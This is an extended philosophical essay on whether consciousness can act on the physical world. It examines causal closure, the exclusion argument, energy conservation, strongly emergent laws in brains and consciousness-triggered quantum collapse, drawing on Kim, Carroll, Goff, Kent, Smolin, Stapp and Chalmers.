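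Chance creates a further problem, because some physical events seem to have no sufficient cause. As far as physicists know, nothing makes a radioactive potassium atom in a nerve cell decay at one moment instead of another. Physics fixes only the odds, which correspond to a half-life of about 1.25 billion years. Montero (2003), in *Varieties of Causal Closure*, reports that philosophers usually deal with such cases by counting a cause as sufficient if it fully determines either the effect or the chances of the possible effects. On this version, a mind that made decays slightly more likely would violate closure, even if each decay looked normal. Montero adds that if quantum events are purely random and nothing causes them in any sense, closure still does not cover them.

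### The exclusion argument

Kim used closure to argue that the mind has no work left to do unless it is physical. Applied to the stove, his exclusion argument starts from four claims:

1. The pain is distinct from the brain state that underlies it.
2. The pain causes the hand to move.
3. The movement of the hand has a sufficient physical cause, namely that brain state or something like it.
4. The movement does not have two separate sufficient causes, as a death does when two bullets strike at once and either would have killed.

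These claims cannot all be true. If the brain state is enough to move the hand, and nothing causes the movement twice over, then a pain distinct from the brain state does not cause it. Kim aimed the argument at both dualists and *non-reductive physicalists*, who think mental properties supervene on physical ones without being identical to them. The philosopher David Papineau uses the same premises to argue for physicalism. He assumes that mental events have physical effects, adds closure and the denial of widespread double causation, and concludes that mental events must be physical events.

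Identity theorists deny that the pain is distinct from the activity of nerve cells. They hold that "pain" and some description of nerve cells refer to the same thing, so there is only one cause. The usual objection is that pain seems able to occur in very different bodies. If an octopus or a Martian can be in pain without having human nerve fibres, then being in pain cannot be the same property as having those fibres fire.

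Non-reductive physicalists usually reply that the comparison with two bullets is misleading. Either bullet could have arrived without the other, so it is a coincidence that both did. But on their view a brain in that state could not have lacked the pain, so no coincidence needs explaining. They can add that pain is often the more informative cause, since the hand would have moved even if slightly different nerve cells had produced the same pain. Menzies (2015), in *The Causal Closure Argument is No Threat to Non-Reductive Physicalism*, also thinks that physicalists can resist the conclusion that every mental property is identical to a physical one. Kim worried that if the pain is not identical to the brain state, it causes nothing, because the brain state is already enough to produce the effect. But that worry is hard to confine to minds. By the same reasoning, an ion channel would cause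 nothing because its atoms are already enough to produce its effects, and physiologists have no reason to accept that.

Dualists have to give up something else. Epiphenomenalists deny that the pain moves the hand. Most interactionists deny closure, and a few dualists accept that an experience and a brain state are regularly each a sufficient cause of the same movement. Saad (2025), in *A dualist theory of experience*, tries to avoid these concessions by distinguishing guaranteeing a movement from causing it, which closure treats as the same. A brain state guarantees a movement if the movement follows from the brain state and the laws of nature, but it may do so without causing the movement. In Saad's example, a major and a sergeant both order their troops to advance. The sergeant's order would have been enough, but the major's order causes the advance because the major outranks the sergeant.

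Saad proposes that experiences relate to brain states roughly as the major relates to the sergeant. In his "delegatory dualism", each kind of experience has a set of typical effects. Under one law of nature, a person has an experience of that kind whenever they have a brain state that would, left to itself, have those same effects. Under another law, the experience produces the effects instead of the brain state. In the stove example, the brain state would have moved the hand, but the accompanying pain moves it instead. The hand goes exactly where a physicist would have predicted. The theory breaks the standard form of closure, but no possible experiment would reveal the break, a condition Saad calls "observational closure".

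One objection is that the theory looks rigged to avoid detection. Saad answers that the matching law is meant to explain why particular brain states come with particular experiences, and that the violations of closure are undetectable only as a by-product. He concedes that the theory makes the same predictions as epiphenomenalism and physicalism. This gives us little reason to believe the theory, but it does show that closure, as philosophers state it, goes beyond the physics. Physicists can test which events follow which, but when two events would each have been enough to produce an effect, they have no instrument that can detect which one caused it.

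Saad also doubts that the evidence for closure is as good as physicalists suppose. He describes a different kind of dualism, in which experiences cause tiny deviations from physical law when nerve cells fire, and ordinary processes amplify these deviations into behaviour. The deviations would be detectable in principle, but he thinks nobody can look for them yet. Unlike delegatory dualism, this theory conflicts with the Core Theory, so any reason to apply the Core Theory to brains counts against it.

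### Would the same argument refute physicalists?

Justin Tiehen is a physicalist who thinks other physicalists make too much of closure. In *Grounding Causal Closure* he points out that principles of this kind are easy to come by. For example, he does not own a harmonica, so every physical event that has a cause has a cause other than his harmonica. This "harmonica closure" is true, but nobody would say it reveals a deep problem about how harmonicas could affect the world.

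Tiehen then constructs a version aimed at identity theorists. Many philosophers believe that different creatures can be in pain in physically different ways, and that mental properties are therefore never identical to physical ones. If they are right, then every physical event that has a cause has a cause that does not involve any mental property identical to a physical property. If this principle replaces ordinary closure in Papineau's argument and the other premises stay the same, it follows that the identity theory is false. Yet even critics of the identity theory agree that it has no difficulty with mental causation. He concludes that whether a closure principle shows that a theory has a causal problem depends on why the principle is true, not just on whether it is true.

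Harmonica closure is true only because the harmonica does not exist. Tiehen suspects that ordinary closure is likewise true only because there are no non-physical events. If so, nobody could know that closure was true without first knowing that dualism was false, and closure would not help in arguing against dualists. It would be more useful if it followed from the nature of causation. Kim once suggested that causes must stand in some spatial relation to their effects, which would exclude a mind with no location. Others have suggested that causes must transfer energy or some similar quantity. Tiehen finds such views far less plausible than physicalism. In *Explaining Causal Closure* he argues that reductive physicalists must stop using causal arguments against dualism, though they may still reject it for other reasons.

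*Overdetermination and Causal Closure* (Ney 2022) defends the causal argument against Tiehen's charge that it is circular. Physics seems to offer the argument some independent evidence. The teams who counted neutrino types at CERN or measured gravity with a platinum disc did not have to assume that souls do not exist. But applying their results to brains means assuming that matter there behaves as it does elsewhere, which many interactionists deny. The charge of circularity is therefore unfair as a criticism of the evidence about matter in general, but it has some force when that evidence is applied to brains.

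### Does interaction violate the conservation of energy?

A much older objection to interactionism goes back to Leibniz. If a non-physical mind moves matter, the objection runs, it must add energy to the physical world or take some away, and physics forbids this. The philosopher John Searle gave a recent version in terms of the total energy of the universe. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, think that this is the wrong quantity to use, since cosmologists are not sure that the universe has a well-defined total energy. They restate the objection for brains:

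1. If non-physical minds influenced brains, brains would not conserve energy.
2. Brains do conserve energy, as a matter of physical necessity.
3. So non-physical minds do not influence brains.

Conservation of energy means that the energy in any region changes only by flowing across the region's boundary. Similarly, if nobody is born or dies in a room, the number of people there changes only when someone walks through a door. The amount of energy in a brain need not stay the same, because the brain constantly gains and loses energy through the blood.

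Many dualists have tried to show that a mind could act without violating conservation of energy. One proposal is that the mind takes energy from one place and puts an equal amount in another. But this still violates local conservation at both places, because the energy doesn't cross the space between them. Another proposal is that the mind has its own energy to exchange. Cucu and Pitts reply that energy in physics has an exact mathematical definition, and nobody knows what rate of change in a belief would balance a one-gram mass moving at two metres per second.

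Lowe once proposed that the mind might slightly alter a constant of nature, such as the charge of the electron, inside the brain. Cucu and Pitts test the idea on a simple field φ in one dimension of space, with a number *k* standing in for the constant. If *k* can vary with time and place, the equations give

∂ε/∂t + ∂j/∂x = ½φ² ∂k/∂t

where ε is the energy per unit length and j is the rate at which energy flows past a point. The left side is zero when flow accounts for every change in energy. It is zero wherever *k* stays constant in time. But where a mind changes *k* and the field is not zero, energy appears or disappears, so Lowe's proposal fails by its own standard.

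The calculation is an instance of a theorem that the mathematician Emmy Noether published in 1918. A system conserves energy if its laws are the same at every time, and momentum if they are the same at every place. The converse also holds, so a system whose laws change over time does not conserve energy. A mind that acts on one brain during one lifetime makes some times and places different from others. Interactionism therefore implies that energy conservation fails in brains, at least if we set quantum mechanics aside.

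Cucu and Pitts advise dualists to accept that energy is not conserved where minds act. Conservation depends on uniform laws, and interactionists hold that the laws are not uniform where minds act. Someone who insists that brains must conserve energy therefore assumes that no outside mind acts on them, which is the point in dispute. Physics would not collapse if interactionists were right, because energy would still be conserved everywhere that minds do not act, such as in refrigerators. Pitts (2019), in *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation*, likewise treats the failure of conservation as a fact about interactionism and asks whether it is an objection or just a consequence that dualists can accept.

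This reply succeeds against attempts to refute dualism without empirical evidence, but it does not make interactionism likely. Cucu and Pitts admit that, without independent arguments for interactionism, refusing to extend conservation to brains would be as unreasonable as making an exception for Venus, and they say that a good objection should come from studying the brain. Measuring the brain's total energy could not reveal a mind that opened a few of the voltage-sensitive channels in nerve membranes, because opening one takes roughly one electronvolt, a minute part of what a brain uses every second. Researchers would need to find nerve cells that fire without an adequate physical cause. Cucu suspects that the neuroscience of voluntary action does leave a gap in the physical causes, but neuroscientists' failure to trace a cause is weak evidence that none exists.

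### From physical laws to physical causes

The exclusion argument is about causes, but the Core Theory's equation has no term for causes. Several philosophers and scientists think the step from the equation to the argument is faulty. Gibb (2015) argues in *The causal closure principle* that recent work on the nature of causation exposes a serious flaw in current formulations of closure.

*Causal Stance* (Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) makes a related case from the way scientists use causal language. Newton's law, *f* = *ma*, treats force and acceleration alike, but in practice people change the force to change the acceleration and usually can't do the reverse. Similarly, warming a room raises the reading on a thermometer, but forcing the reading up does not warm the room. On a widely used account of causation, this asymmetry distinguishes a cause from an effect, and the equations of physics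 leave it out. So physical determinism, the claim that physical states fix later physical states, is not the same as causal closure, and Kim was wrong to equate them.

To show that the two can differ, they describe a system with two levels. The upper level sets a target, and a feedback mechanism adjusts the lower level until it meets the target, much as a thermostat controls a boiler. In causal terms, the upper level acts on the lower one, so the lower level is not closed. Yet a single set of physical equations covers the whole system, and nothing non-physical is involved.

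Ohmura and Kuniyoshi are right about the distinction, but it does not undermine the rule about explaining brains. The argument for the rule relies on known laws fixing what particles do, and they accept that the laws do this. Even the "mental" level in their model includes physical parts of its own. They defend describing some physical processes as mental causes, which the permissive reading already allows.

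Pinheiro da Silva (2026), in *Hylomorphism and the Causal Closure of the Physical*, argues against a stricter kind of closure, in which the smallest parts of things and the forces between them completely determine everything. Hylomorphism is the Aristotelian view that things consist of matter and form, or structure, and its modern defenders hold that structure is a real cause. His main example is the fractional quantum Hall effect, which occurs in electrons confined to a thin layer, close to absolute zero, in a strong magnetic field. Under certain conditions, theory predicts one state of lowest energy if the layer is a sphere and three if it is shaped like a doughnut. The electrical repulsion between two neighbouring electrons is the same in both cases, so he concludes that the shape of the whole explains the difference.

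The shape does make a difference, but it is an ordinary physical fact about where the electrons can go. No physicist would try to predict what electrons do from the force between them without also knowing how they are arranged. Physicists obtain the number three by applying quantum mechanics to electrons on a doughnut, so the known laws and the full physical situation are together enough. (The example is also theoretical. A magnetic field pointing outwards all over a closed surface would need an isolated magnetic pole inside, and nobody has ever found one.)

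His other example comes from biology. Bacteria use an enzyme built mainly from RNA to trim certain molecules, and some plants do the same job with an enzyme made entirely of protein. When experimenters replaced the bacterial enzyme with the plant one, the bacteria survived. We can't explain why cells keep either enzyme without mentioning the job they both do. This is a good reason to reject the strict reading of the rule, but it doesn't suggest that any molecule in either cell departs from the Core Theory.

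Pinheiro da Silva does not expect that either. He keeps a modest form of closure, in which no non-physical force adds to the forces of physics, but larger structures select which of the physically possible outcomes occurs. This poses no problem if the structures are part of the physical state. If he means that two brains in the same complete physical state could differ in what they are likely to do next because of something outside that state, he needs strong emergence and new laws.

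### Carroll's two-way choice

Carroll's own argument doesn't need to mention causes. The Core Theory already predicts what a given brain will do, or the probability of each outcome, so anyone who proposes a non-physicalist theory of mind must either change the Core Theory's dynamics or accept that their proposal makes no difference to behaviour.

Carroll does not claim that the first option is impossible. A theorist could suppose, for example, that an electron's charge depends on the mental situation around it, which would change the rate of chemical reactions in the brain. But the theorist would then have to explain what a mental situation is, how it develops over time and exactly how much it changes the charge. Carroll notes that such changes would seem to violate the conservation of energy and momentum, and asks whether some mental store of energy makes up the difference. Cucu and Pitts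 would tell the theorist to accept the violation. The theorist would still need exact equations, which no interactionist has yet provided.

The second option is to leave behaviour unchanged. Carroll equates this with saying that the mental ingredient has no effect on matter. He reasons that if a brain state inevitably leads to a mental state, which inevitably leads to some behaviour, one might as well say that the brain state leads to the behaviour. That is true for someone who only wants to predict the behaviour, but Saad would deny that it makes the mental state idle, and so would Russellian monists such as Goff. In a long row of dominoes, the fall of the first is enough to predict the fall of the last, but the ones in between are still causes. If someone removes a middle domino, however, the last one stays up. When philosophers imagine zombies, they are asking whether removing the pain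 would leave the hand on the stove.

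## Whether new laws could appear in complex brains

Accelerators test the Core Theory on a few particles at a time, but a human brain contains about 10²⁷. A law that had no effect when two protons collided, but moved ions once enough matter was arranged in the right way, could have gone undetected in every accelerator experiment so far. Carroll admits that existing data do not necessarily rule out such laws. They are probably the best hope for anyone who takes the first of his two options and changes the dynamics.

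A large number of particles is unlikely to produce a new law by itself. A pea-sized piece of superconductor contains more than 10²⁰ electrons, many of them acting together, yet values of the electron's charge based on superconducting circuits agree with values from other methods to better than one part in a million. But a superconductor repeats the same simple pattern throughout, unlike a brain, so a new law would more plausibly depend on how the particles are arranged.

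### Physics inside a conscious being

Page says there is almost no direct evidence about conscious beings, partly because physicists do very few fundamental experiments inside them. He points out that inanimate matter is easier to handle and feels no pain. He also describes an effect that physicists could have missed.

An alert person's experience contains many bits of information at once, such as all the details of a visual scene. Yet at any one point in the brain, only about six kinds of field are noticeably active: those of gravitons, photons, neutrinos, electrons, quarks and gluons. Page argues that simple combinations of so few fields at single points could not account for so many different experiences. The quantities that link experience to matter, which he calls "awareness operators", must therefore depend on many places at once. In the version he finds simplest, they determine which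 experiences occur and do not affect matter. But they might also contribute to the Hamiltonian, the quantity that governs how a quantum state changes over time. One side of a conscious region could then respond immediately to the other, and a signal could cross the region faster than light.

The effect would be tiny. Page guesses that the smallest region able to hold the information is a cube of about a thousand water molecules, three nanometres across. An instantaneous signal crossing it would beat light by about 10 attoseconds (10⁻¹⁷ seconds). If the region were 10 centimetres across, roughly the size of the back part of the cortex, the signal would gain about 300 picoseconds. Page considers the effect improbable and thinks it worth investigating only because the discovery would be astonishing.

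Page's argument about information supports less than he needs it to. A pattern of activity across many nerve cells also holds far more information than any single point, yet each cell can still respond only to its immediate surroundings. Page argues only that awareness operators might act back on matter, and he gives no reason to think that they do.

Magnetic resonance scans also provide slightly more direct evidence than his remark suggests. A scanner detects hydrogen nuclei, which are single protons, by the radio frequency at which they respond in a strong magnetic field. That frequency depends on the proton's charge and mass. In a conscious volunteer's head, researchers can distinguish molecules whose frequencies differ by less than one part in a million. If protons in a working brain were even 0.01% heavier than protons elsewhere, water in the brain would respond at a measurably different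 frequency from water in the neck. Scans show no such difference, which rules out a change that large to every proton in the brain, but not a brief change to a few particles.

### What a new law would have to do

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, sort kinds of emergence by how a theory of the whole relates to a theory of the parts:

- Type 0 (featureless) involves no division into parts. Newton's mechanics emerges from quantum mechanics in this way.
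- In Type 1 (local), each larger thing consists of its own nearby parts, as a small volume of fluid consists of molecules.
- In Type 2 (nonlocal), a larger thing can depend on widely scattered parts, as a treaty or perhaps a mental state does.
- In Type 3 (augmented), the larger-scale theory contains new variables that the state of the parts does not fix.

A new law for brains could be of Type 2 or Type 3. For both, Carroll and Parola write a rule for a single particle that amounts to this:

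next state = what the particle does alone + effect of nearby particles + σ × new effect

The first two terms are ordinary physics. The symbol σ is a "filter function", a number that depends on the state of the whole system. It has to be zero or nearly zero wherever physicists have tested the Core Theory, including in accelerators, but large enough to matter in a brain.

In the Type 2 version, the new effect depends only on particles, though some of them may be far away. Someone who knew the corrected law and the state of every particle could still predict everything. An experiment that found electrons behaving anomalously in brains would therefore refute the Core Theory's account of brains without showing that minds are non-physical. To an observer, it might look as if the mind were pushing the electrons, which Carroll and Parola call counterfeit downward causation. Interactionists need something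 like the Type 3 version, in which the new effect also depends on the extra variables, so two brains with exactly the same particles in the same states could behave differently.

Carroll describes a more concrete version in his own paper. The mass *m* and charge *q* of a particle are fixed numbers in the Core Theory, and he imagines replacing them with *m*(S) and *q*(S), which depend on the wider physical or mental situation S. S might include a measure of complexity, or integrated information theory's measure of how far a system works as a single whole.

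Even a small change in the electron's mass would have large effects. The energy that binds the electron in a hydrogen atom is proportional to that mass, so a 1% increase would add about 0.14 eV, twice the energy involved when an ion crosses the voltage of a resting nerve membrane. The added mass would also require a source of energy, unless energy conservation fails in brains, as some dualists accept. An electron's mass is equivalent to about 511,000 eV, and 1% of that is ten thousand times what a cell gets from splitting one molecule of ATP.

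The deeper problem with Carroll's modified rule is locality. Because the Core Theory is local, an electron in a rock and an electron in a brain would behave identically if the fields right around them matched exactly. Under the modified rule, the electron in the brain could have a different mass because of what nerve cells several centimetres away were doing. A new field might transmit the nerve cells' influence to the electron, but if that field obeyed quantum field theory, it would be subject to the experimental limits on new particles and forces.

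Carroll and Parola add that a full theory would have to avoid runaway instabilities and respect gauge invariance, a symmetry closely tied to the conservation of electric charge. They see no reason in current physics to expect such a law and many reasons to doubt it, but accept that it is logically possible.

### How crowded a brain is

Carroll argues that the 10²⁷ particles in a brain are not crowded enough to give a reason to expect the Core Theory to fail there, because a brain is practically empty space by the standards of particle physics. He measures this with the electron's Compton wavelength, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres, which is roughly the smallest region in which physicists can treat an electron as a single particle. A cube of that width has a volume of 8 × 10⁻³⁰ cubic centimetres, so a brain of 1,260 cubic centimetres holds about 10³² of these cubes and has fewer than one particle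 for every 100,000 of them. Carroll considers the electron's wavelength a conservative choice. The proton's Compton wavelength is about 1,800 times shorter, and using it would make the brain look billions of times emptier.

A litre of tap water would give nearly the same result, so density gives physicists no more reason to expect new laws in a brain than in water. But strong emergentists think brains are special because of their organisation, which the estimate does not measure. Carroll adds that almost all of the brain is too far from any given electron to affect that electron, however complex the brain may be. That follows if physics is local, but a strongly emergent law would break locality. The estimate therefore removes a physical reason for expecting the Core Theory to break down in brains, but it does not show that the theory never does.

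### Goff's reply

Goff thinks strong emergence would not require modifying the Core Theory. In *Putting Consciousness First*, he suggests that the theory could be a complete account of what particles and fields can do by themselves. A conscious brain would have further powers as a whole, and these would combine with the powers of its particles to determine what happens. He describes this as a new neurobiological theory taking effect rather than quantum field theory breaking down.

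We can test this reply with his superintelligence, which knows only the Core Theory. Suppose it also knows the complete state of a brain and calculates that a certain sodium ion has a one-in-a-million chance of being inside a nerve cell a millisecond later. But whenever a brain is in that state, the ion does end up inside. Goff could compare this to a nail under a magnet. Someone who knew only the law of gravity would wrongly expect the nail to fall, but we wouldn't conclude that the law of gravity is false.

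The comparison fails because the law of gravity describes only one force among several, while the Core Theory's equation takes the complete state of all the fields in a brain and gives the odds of every later state. Another power could change those odds only if the equation were wrong. Carroll likewise argues in *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)* that strong emergence cannot create new behaviour without violating the Core Theory. Goff can still call the theory "complete on its own terms", but only if those terms exclude conscious brains, an exception physicists do not normally make.

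Much of this dispute is about the word "modify". Goff and Carroll agree that the particles would end up somewhere the Core Theory did not predict, and that emergentists would have serious theoretical work to do. Goff wants them to explain how the powers of wholes and parts combine, while Carroll wants them to provide equations.

*What is emergence, after all?* (2025) argues that appeals to strong emergence in consciousness fall outside the scientific method because they introduce causes with no basis in the underlying matter. This seems too strict. A law with an exact filter function would make predictions that an experiment could refute, although nobody has proposed such a law.

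Some people who believe that wholes influence their parts do not expect microphysics to make wrong predictions. In *Recognising Top-Down Causation*, Ellis (2012) argues that wholes influence their parts in brains and digital computers without contradicting microphysics. For instance, a program affects which transistors switch, while every transistor obeys the usual laws. According to *Emergence* (2025), Ellis and the physicist Barbara Drossel both think that solids and similar materials are examples of strong emergence. But the discussion there uses Chalmers's deductive definition, which does not by itself require any particle to leave its predicted path.

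### Would researchers have noticed by now?

Goff regards strong emergence as an open empirical question. The main argument against it, which he attributes to a 2001 work by Papineau, is inductive. If brains contained strongly emergent powers, researchers would probably have found them by now. They have not, so such powers probably do not exist.

Goff once accepted this argument, but conversations with neuroscientists led him to doubt its first premise. He notes that a single pixel in a functional MRI scan covers about 5.5 million nerve cells, at least 22 billion connections between cells, and 220 kilometres of the fibres that carry their signals. In 2021 he also noted that the wiring diagram of a maggot's brain was only 70% complete. Researchers have since finished mapping the brains of a fly larva, in 2023, and an adult fly, in 2024. The adult fly's brain has about 140,000 nerve cells, compared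 with 86 billion in a human brain.

These facts support Goff's claim that nobody knows how nerve cells carry out most of the brain's functions. They do less to weaken Papineau's argument, because scans and wiring diagrams are poorly suited to detecting special forces. A scan that averages over millions of cells could not reveal a single ion departing from known physics, and a wiring diagram shows only which cells connect. Electrodes provide better evidence, since physiologists have been able to record the current through a single ion channel since the 1970s, and ordinary electrochemistry accounts for what they find. Goff himself says that the brain's basic chemistry is well understood.

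However, much of this work uses isolated cells or slices of tissue, which would not reveal a law that operated only in an intact, conscious brain. Papineau's argument is therefore strong against a force that acts in every nerve cell, but considerably weaker against a small effect that depends on the state of the whole brain.

### Kent's toy models

Kent (2019), in *Toy Models of Top Down Causation*, uses a row of black or white cells to show one way a whole could influence its parts while the parts go on obeying exact rules. At every step, a cell's new colour depends on its own previous colour and those of its two neighbours. It becomes white if all three were black, all three were white, or only the left one was black. Otherwise it becomes black. This rule, known as rule 110, produces a regular background pattern. Disturbances called gliders travel through it like particles, and new gliders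 can emerge when they collide.

Kent then adds chance by letting at most one cell at a time take the wrong colour. An error far from any glider usually dies out, but an error near a glider can change or destroy it. For one pair of gliders, Kent tried an error at each of 21 cells between them. Six of the errors made no lasting difference, and three led to a single glider.

The top-down influence is a further law that changes the odds of the errors according to the gliders that would result. Suppose each of the 21 errors has a 1% chance, which leaves a 79% chance of no error. If the law permits only outcomes in which the gliders end up as they would have without an error, the 15 harmful errors never happen. The permitted outcomes had a combined chance of 85%, and scaling this up to 100% raises the chance of no error to about 93%. If the law instead permits only the single glider, the chance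 of that outcome rises from 3% to 100%. Rule 110 still holds exactly everywhere else. An experimenter who studied errors only in places without gliders would see nothing unusual.

In these models, the gliders stand for physical systems with some elementary form of consciousness, larger than particles but smaller than brains. Kent explains that an error need not respond instantly to distant gliders, or to future ones, even if it appears to, because the gliders' earlier states determine their later ones, and slower-than-light signals could have brought the information in time. Top-down causation is therefore compatible with relativity. But something unknown would have to carry the signals, and Kent does not say what.

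Kent does not offer the models as realistic physics, and he says there is no physical evidence that the known laws fail to describe the brain. His motive is philosophical. He argued in *Quanta and Qualia* (2016) that the known laws cannot explain consciousness, and he finds it hard to believe that experience would suit our survival so well if it had no effects. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), he puts the chance of new dynamical laws connected with consciousness at 20%, which is a personal judgement. He says their effects would have to be very subtle, since physicists have seen no dramatic anomalies in living creatures.

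### Events without precedent

In *Physics, Time and Qualia*, Cortês, Smolin and Verde (2021) try to rebuild physics so that experience has a role from the start. They define an event as a process in which something indefinite becomes definite, and treat time as active and fundamental. In *On the place of qualia in a relational universe*, Smolin (2020) develops a closely related theory in more detail.

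Smolin proposes a principle of precedence, under which a quantum system in a state that has occurred many times before gets its next outcome by a random pick from the outcomes on those earlier occasions. With enough precedents, this gives the same odds as ordinary quantum mechanics. A state that has never occurred before has no precedents, so the past does not determine its outcome or even the usual odds. Smolin also proposes that these unprecedented states are the ones that accompany conscious perception.

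Single atoms are too common, but Smolin thinks a large molecule in a coherent quantum state might be novel enough for a strongly emergent law to apply to it. The law would act on the whole molecule, perhaps favouring one way of folding a protein over another, and its effect would be too weak for anyone to have noticed yet.

Novelty alone is a weak criterion for consciousness. The exact arrangement of molecules in a bowl of soup has probably never occurred before, but few people think soup is conscious. Smolin can exclude soup by also requiring entanglement, in which the parts of a system share a single quantum state. But his proposal then requires large entangled states in a warm brain, and he admits that finding them seems unlikely on present evidence. His best suggestion is the nuclear spins of phosphorus atoms, which the physicist Matthew Fisher thinks might be protected from disturbance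 inside phosphate groups.

*Condensed Past, Thick Present* (2026) takes up Smolin's link between unprecedented events and conscious perception, but acknowledges that Smolin does not claim to explain how matter and consciousness are related. Goff would like the idea's predictions spelt out, such as whether unprecedented events are more common at the front of the brain than at the back.

A theory can link experience to the passage of time without proposing a special influence in brains. In *Causal Set Quantum Gravity and the Hard Problem of Consciousness* (2022), the physicist Fay Dowker suggests that spacetime grows as tiny indivisible units continually come into being, and that a conscious experience is this process happening in the relevant parts of a brain. The same process creates all matter. Consciousness would then not be a separate thing that acts on the brain's matter, because it would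 be the process that brings that matter into being.

### How to look for a new law

If a computer model of a brain failed to match the real brain, that would be weak evidence for new physical laws. Researchers have had a wiring diagram of a roundworm's 302 nerve cells since the 1980s, and they still can't predict much of what the worm does. Missing measurements are a much more likely explanation for this than unknown physics.

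A nerve cell that behaved differently in a conscious brain than in a dish would not be good evidence either. Carroll gives the example of bacteria that switch genes on or off depending on how many other bacteria are nearby. They can do this because they have internal machinery that detects their surroundings. Nerve cells have such machinery too, but electrons do not. A convincing experiment would have to show ions or electrons departing from known physics when their immediate surroundings were the same.

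For example, researchers could compare one kind of ion channel in conscious and unconscious brains. Channels open and close at random as molecules jostle them. Suppose known physics implied that a channel would be open 50% of the time, and a new law raised this to 51%. Detecting the difference with the confidence that particle physicists demand for a discovery would take about 60,000 independent observations. Collecting them might be feasible, but keeping other conditions equal would be much harder. Many anaesthetics act directly on ion channels, and sleep changes the brain's chemistry, so a difference of one percentage point would have many ordinary explanations.

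Page's effect would be more distinctive, because ordinary chemistry can't make a signal travel faster than light. He suggests sending x-rays into one side of a conscious region and checking whether any emerge from the other side sooner than light could have crossed it. But the x-rays would probably have far more energy than the effect, so any influence on them would be extremely weak. Thin probes on either side of the region might work better, but they could cause pain or injury. Page doubts that anyone will settle the question in his lifetime.

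Other tests could begin outside the brain. Kent lists experiments on living organisms and searches for anomalous outputs from quantum computers. Quantum computers are especially relevant to Smolin's theory because they can put dozens of components into entangled states that have almost certainly never existed before. Their results so far fit ordinary quantum mechanics to within the noise, which could hide a small departure.

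A failed search for a new law would count against any theory that predicted where the law would take effect and how strongly. Without such a prediction, an emergentist could always reply that the system was not complex enough or that the effect was too small to detect.

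## Whether quantum measurement leaves room for mind

When an impulse reaches a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, the first cell releases its chemical messenger only some of the time. If part of that uncertainty is quantum, the Core Theory gives only the probability of a release. An interactionist might therefore hope that the mind determines whether the release happens, without violating any law of physics.

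### Smooth evolution and collapse

Textbook quantum mechanics has two rules for how a physical state changes. Most of the time the state changes smoothly and deterministically, following the Schrödinger equation. This equation readily produces superpositions. For example, an electron's state can combine "on the left" and "on the right", each with a number called an amplitude.

The other rule applies when someone measures the electron. The measurement finds it in one place, and the state "collapses" to match. Under the Born rule, the probability of each outcome is the squared size of its amplitude. Amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, for example, give probabilities of 36% and 64%. Carroll stresses that the rule has no hidden structure, so once the amplitudes are fixed, the outcome is random.

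Textbooks don't define "measurement". A detector consists of atoms, so the Schrödinger equation ought to apply to it too, and the equation predicts that the detector will end up in a superposition of registering "left" and registering "right". If a person then reads the detector, the equation puts that person's brain into a superposition as well. Yet people always see one result. Physicists call this the measurement problem.

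Mind might play a role in quantum measurement, either by triggering the collapse or by picking the outcome. Chalmers once scorned such ideas. DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, recall that he attributed them to a "Law of Minimization of Mystery", the hope that two mysteries have a common source. He later helped develop one of the most detailed theories of this kind.

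### Solutions without mind

Several theories solve the measurement problem without reference to minds. In the many-worlds theory, collapse never happens. The person reading the detector splits, in effect, into two people who each see one result. In pilot-wave theories, every particle always has a definite position, and the wave function guides its motion. Objective-collapse theories change the Schrödinger equation so that superpositions collapse by themselves. In the best-known version, a single particle does this about once in a few hundred million years. But a detector's needle contains so many entangled particles that one of them collapses almost at once, which collapses the superposition of the whole needle.

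Physicists disagree about which theory of quantum measurement is right, but the existence of theories that give consciousness no role is enough for Carroll to conclude that the measurement problem is not evidence against physicalism. In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, Chalmers and McQueen (2021) agree that nobody is forced to give consciousness a role, but reply that if the existence of rivals were a reason to reject a theory, we would have to reject every theory of measurement. That is fair, but the rivals do have one advantage, because physicists can use them to make predictions without first settling which systems are conscious.

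### Consciousness as the trigger of collapse

In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who makes a measurement with two possible results in a sealed laboratory. If the Schrödinger equation applied to the friend, the friend would be in a superposition of seeing both results until Wigner asked which one had occurred. Wigner thought this absurd and concluded that conscious beings must obey a different equation. He later gave up the idea. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) reports that he did so after learning of the first paper on decoherence, the process by which contact with the surroundings makes superpositions undetectable.

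Stapp (2001), in *Quantum Theory and the Role of Mind in Nature*, gives the mind a larger role. In his theory, a person also chooses which question to put to nature, and so which quantity the collapse makes definite. By asking the same question repeatedly, the person can hold a brain state in place through the quantum Zeno effect.

Suppose smooth evolution would carry a two-state system from A to B in one second. If nobody looks until the end, the system is certain to be in B. If someone checks it ten times at equal intervals, there is a 78% chance of finding it in A every time, and with a hundred checks the chance is nearly 98%. At each check the system has barely begun to leave A, so it almost always collapses back to A and its evolution starts over.

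Stapp proposes that mental effort works like rapid checking. *Quantum physics in neuroscience and psychology* (Schwartz, Stapp and Beauregard, 2005) applies the idea to psychotherapy. Some patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned to reinterpret their urges and redirect their attention. In those who responded, metabolism changed in the caudate nucleus, a deep brain region. The paper treats conscious effort as a cause in its own right, whose origins may be impossible to trace even in principle.

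The therapy results do not favour this theory over ordinary neuroscience. Physicalists, too, expect effort to change the brain, because they think effort is something the brain does. The theory also has no law that determines which question a mind will ask, or how often. Chalmers and McQueen point out that Stapp takes this step as primitive.

Their own model avoids the step because the same thing always collapses, either consciousness itself or the brain state that goes with it. In the simplest version, consciousness can never be in a superposition. When a superposition in the world reaches the part of the brain that underlies experience, everything entangled with that part collapses to one alternative, with probabilities given by the Born rule.

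The Zeno effect rules out this version. A sleeping brain that evolves smoothly towards waking must pass through superpositions of "asleep" and "awake", at first with only a tiny share of "awake". If such superpositions are forbidden, the brain collapses at once, almost certainly to "asleep". This repeats at every later instant, so nobody could ever wake up, and consciousness could never have appeared in a universe that began without it.

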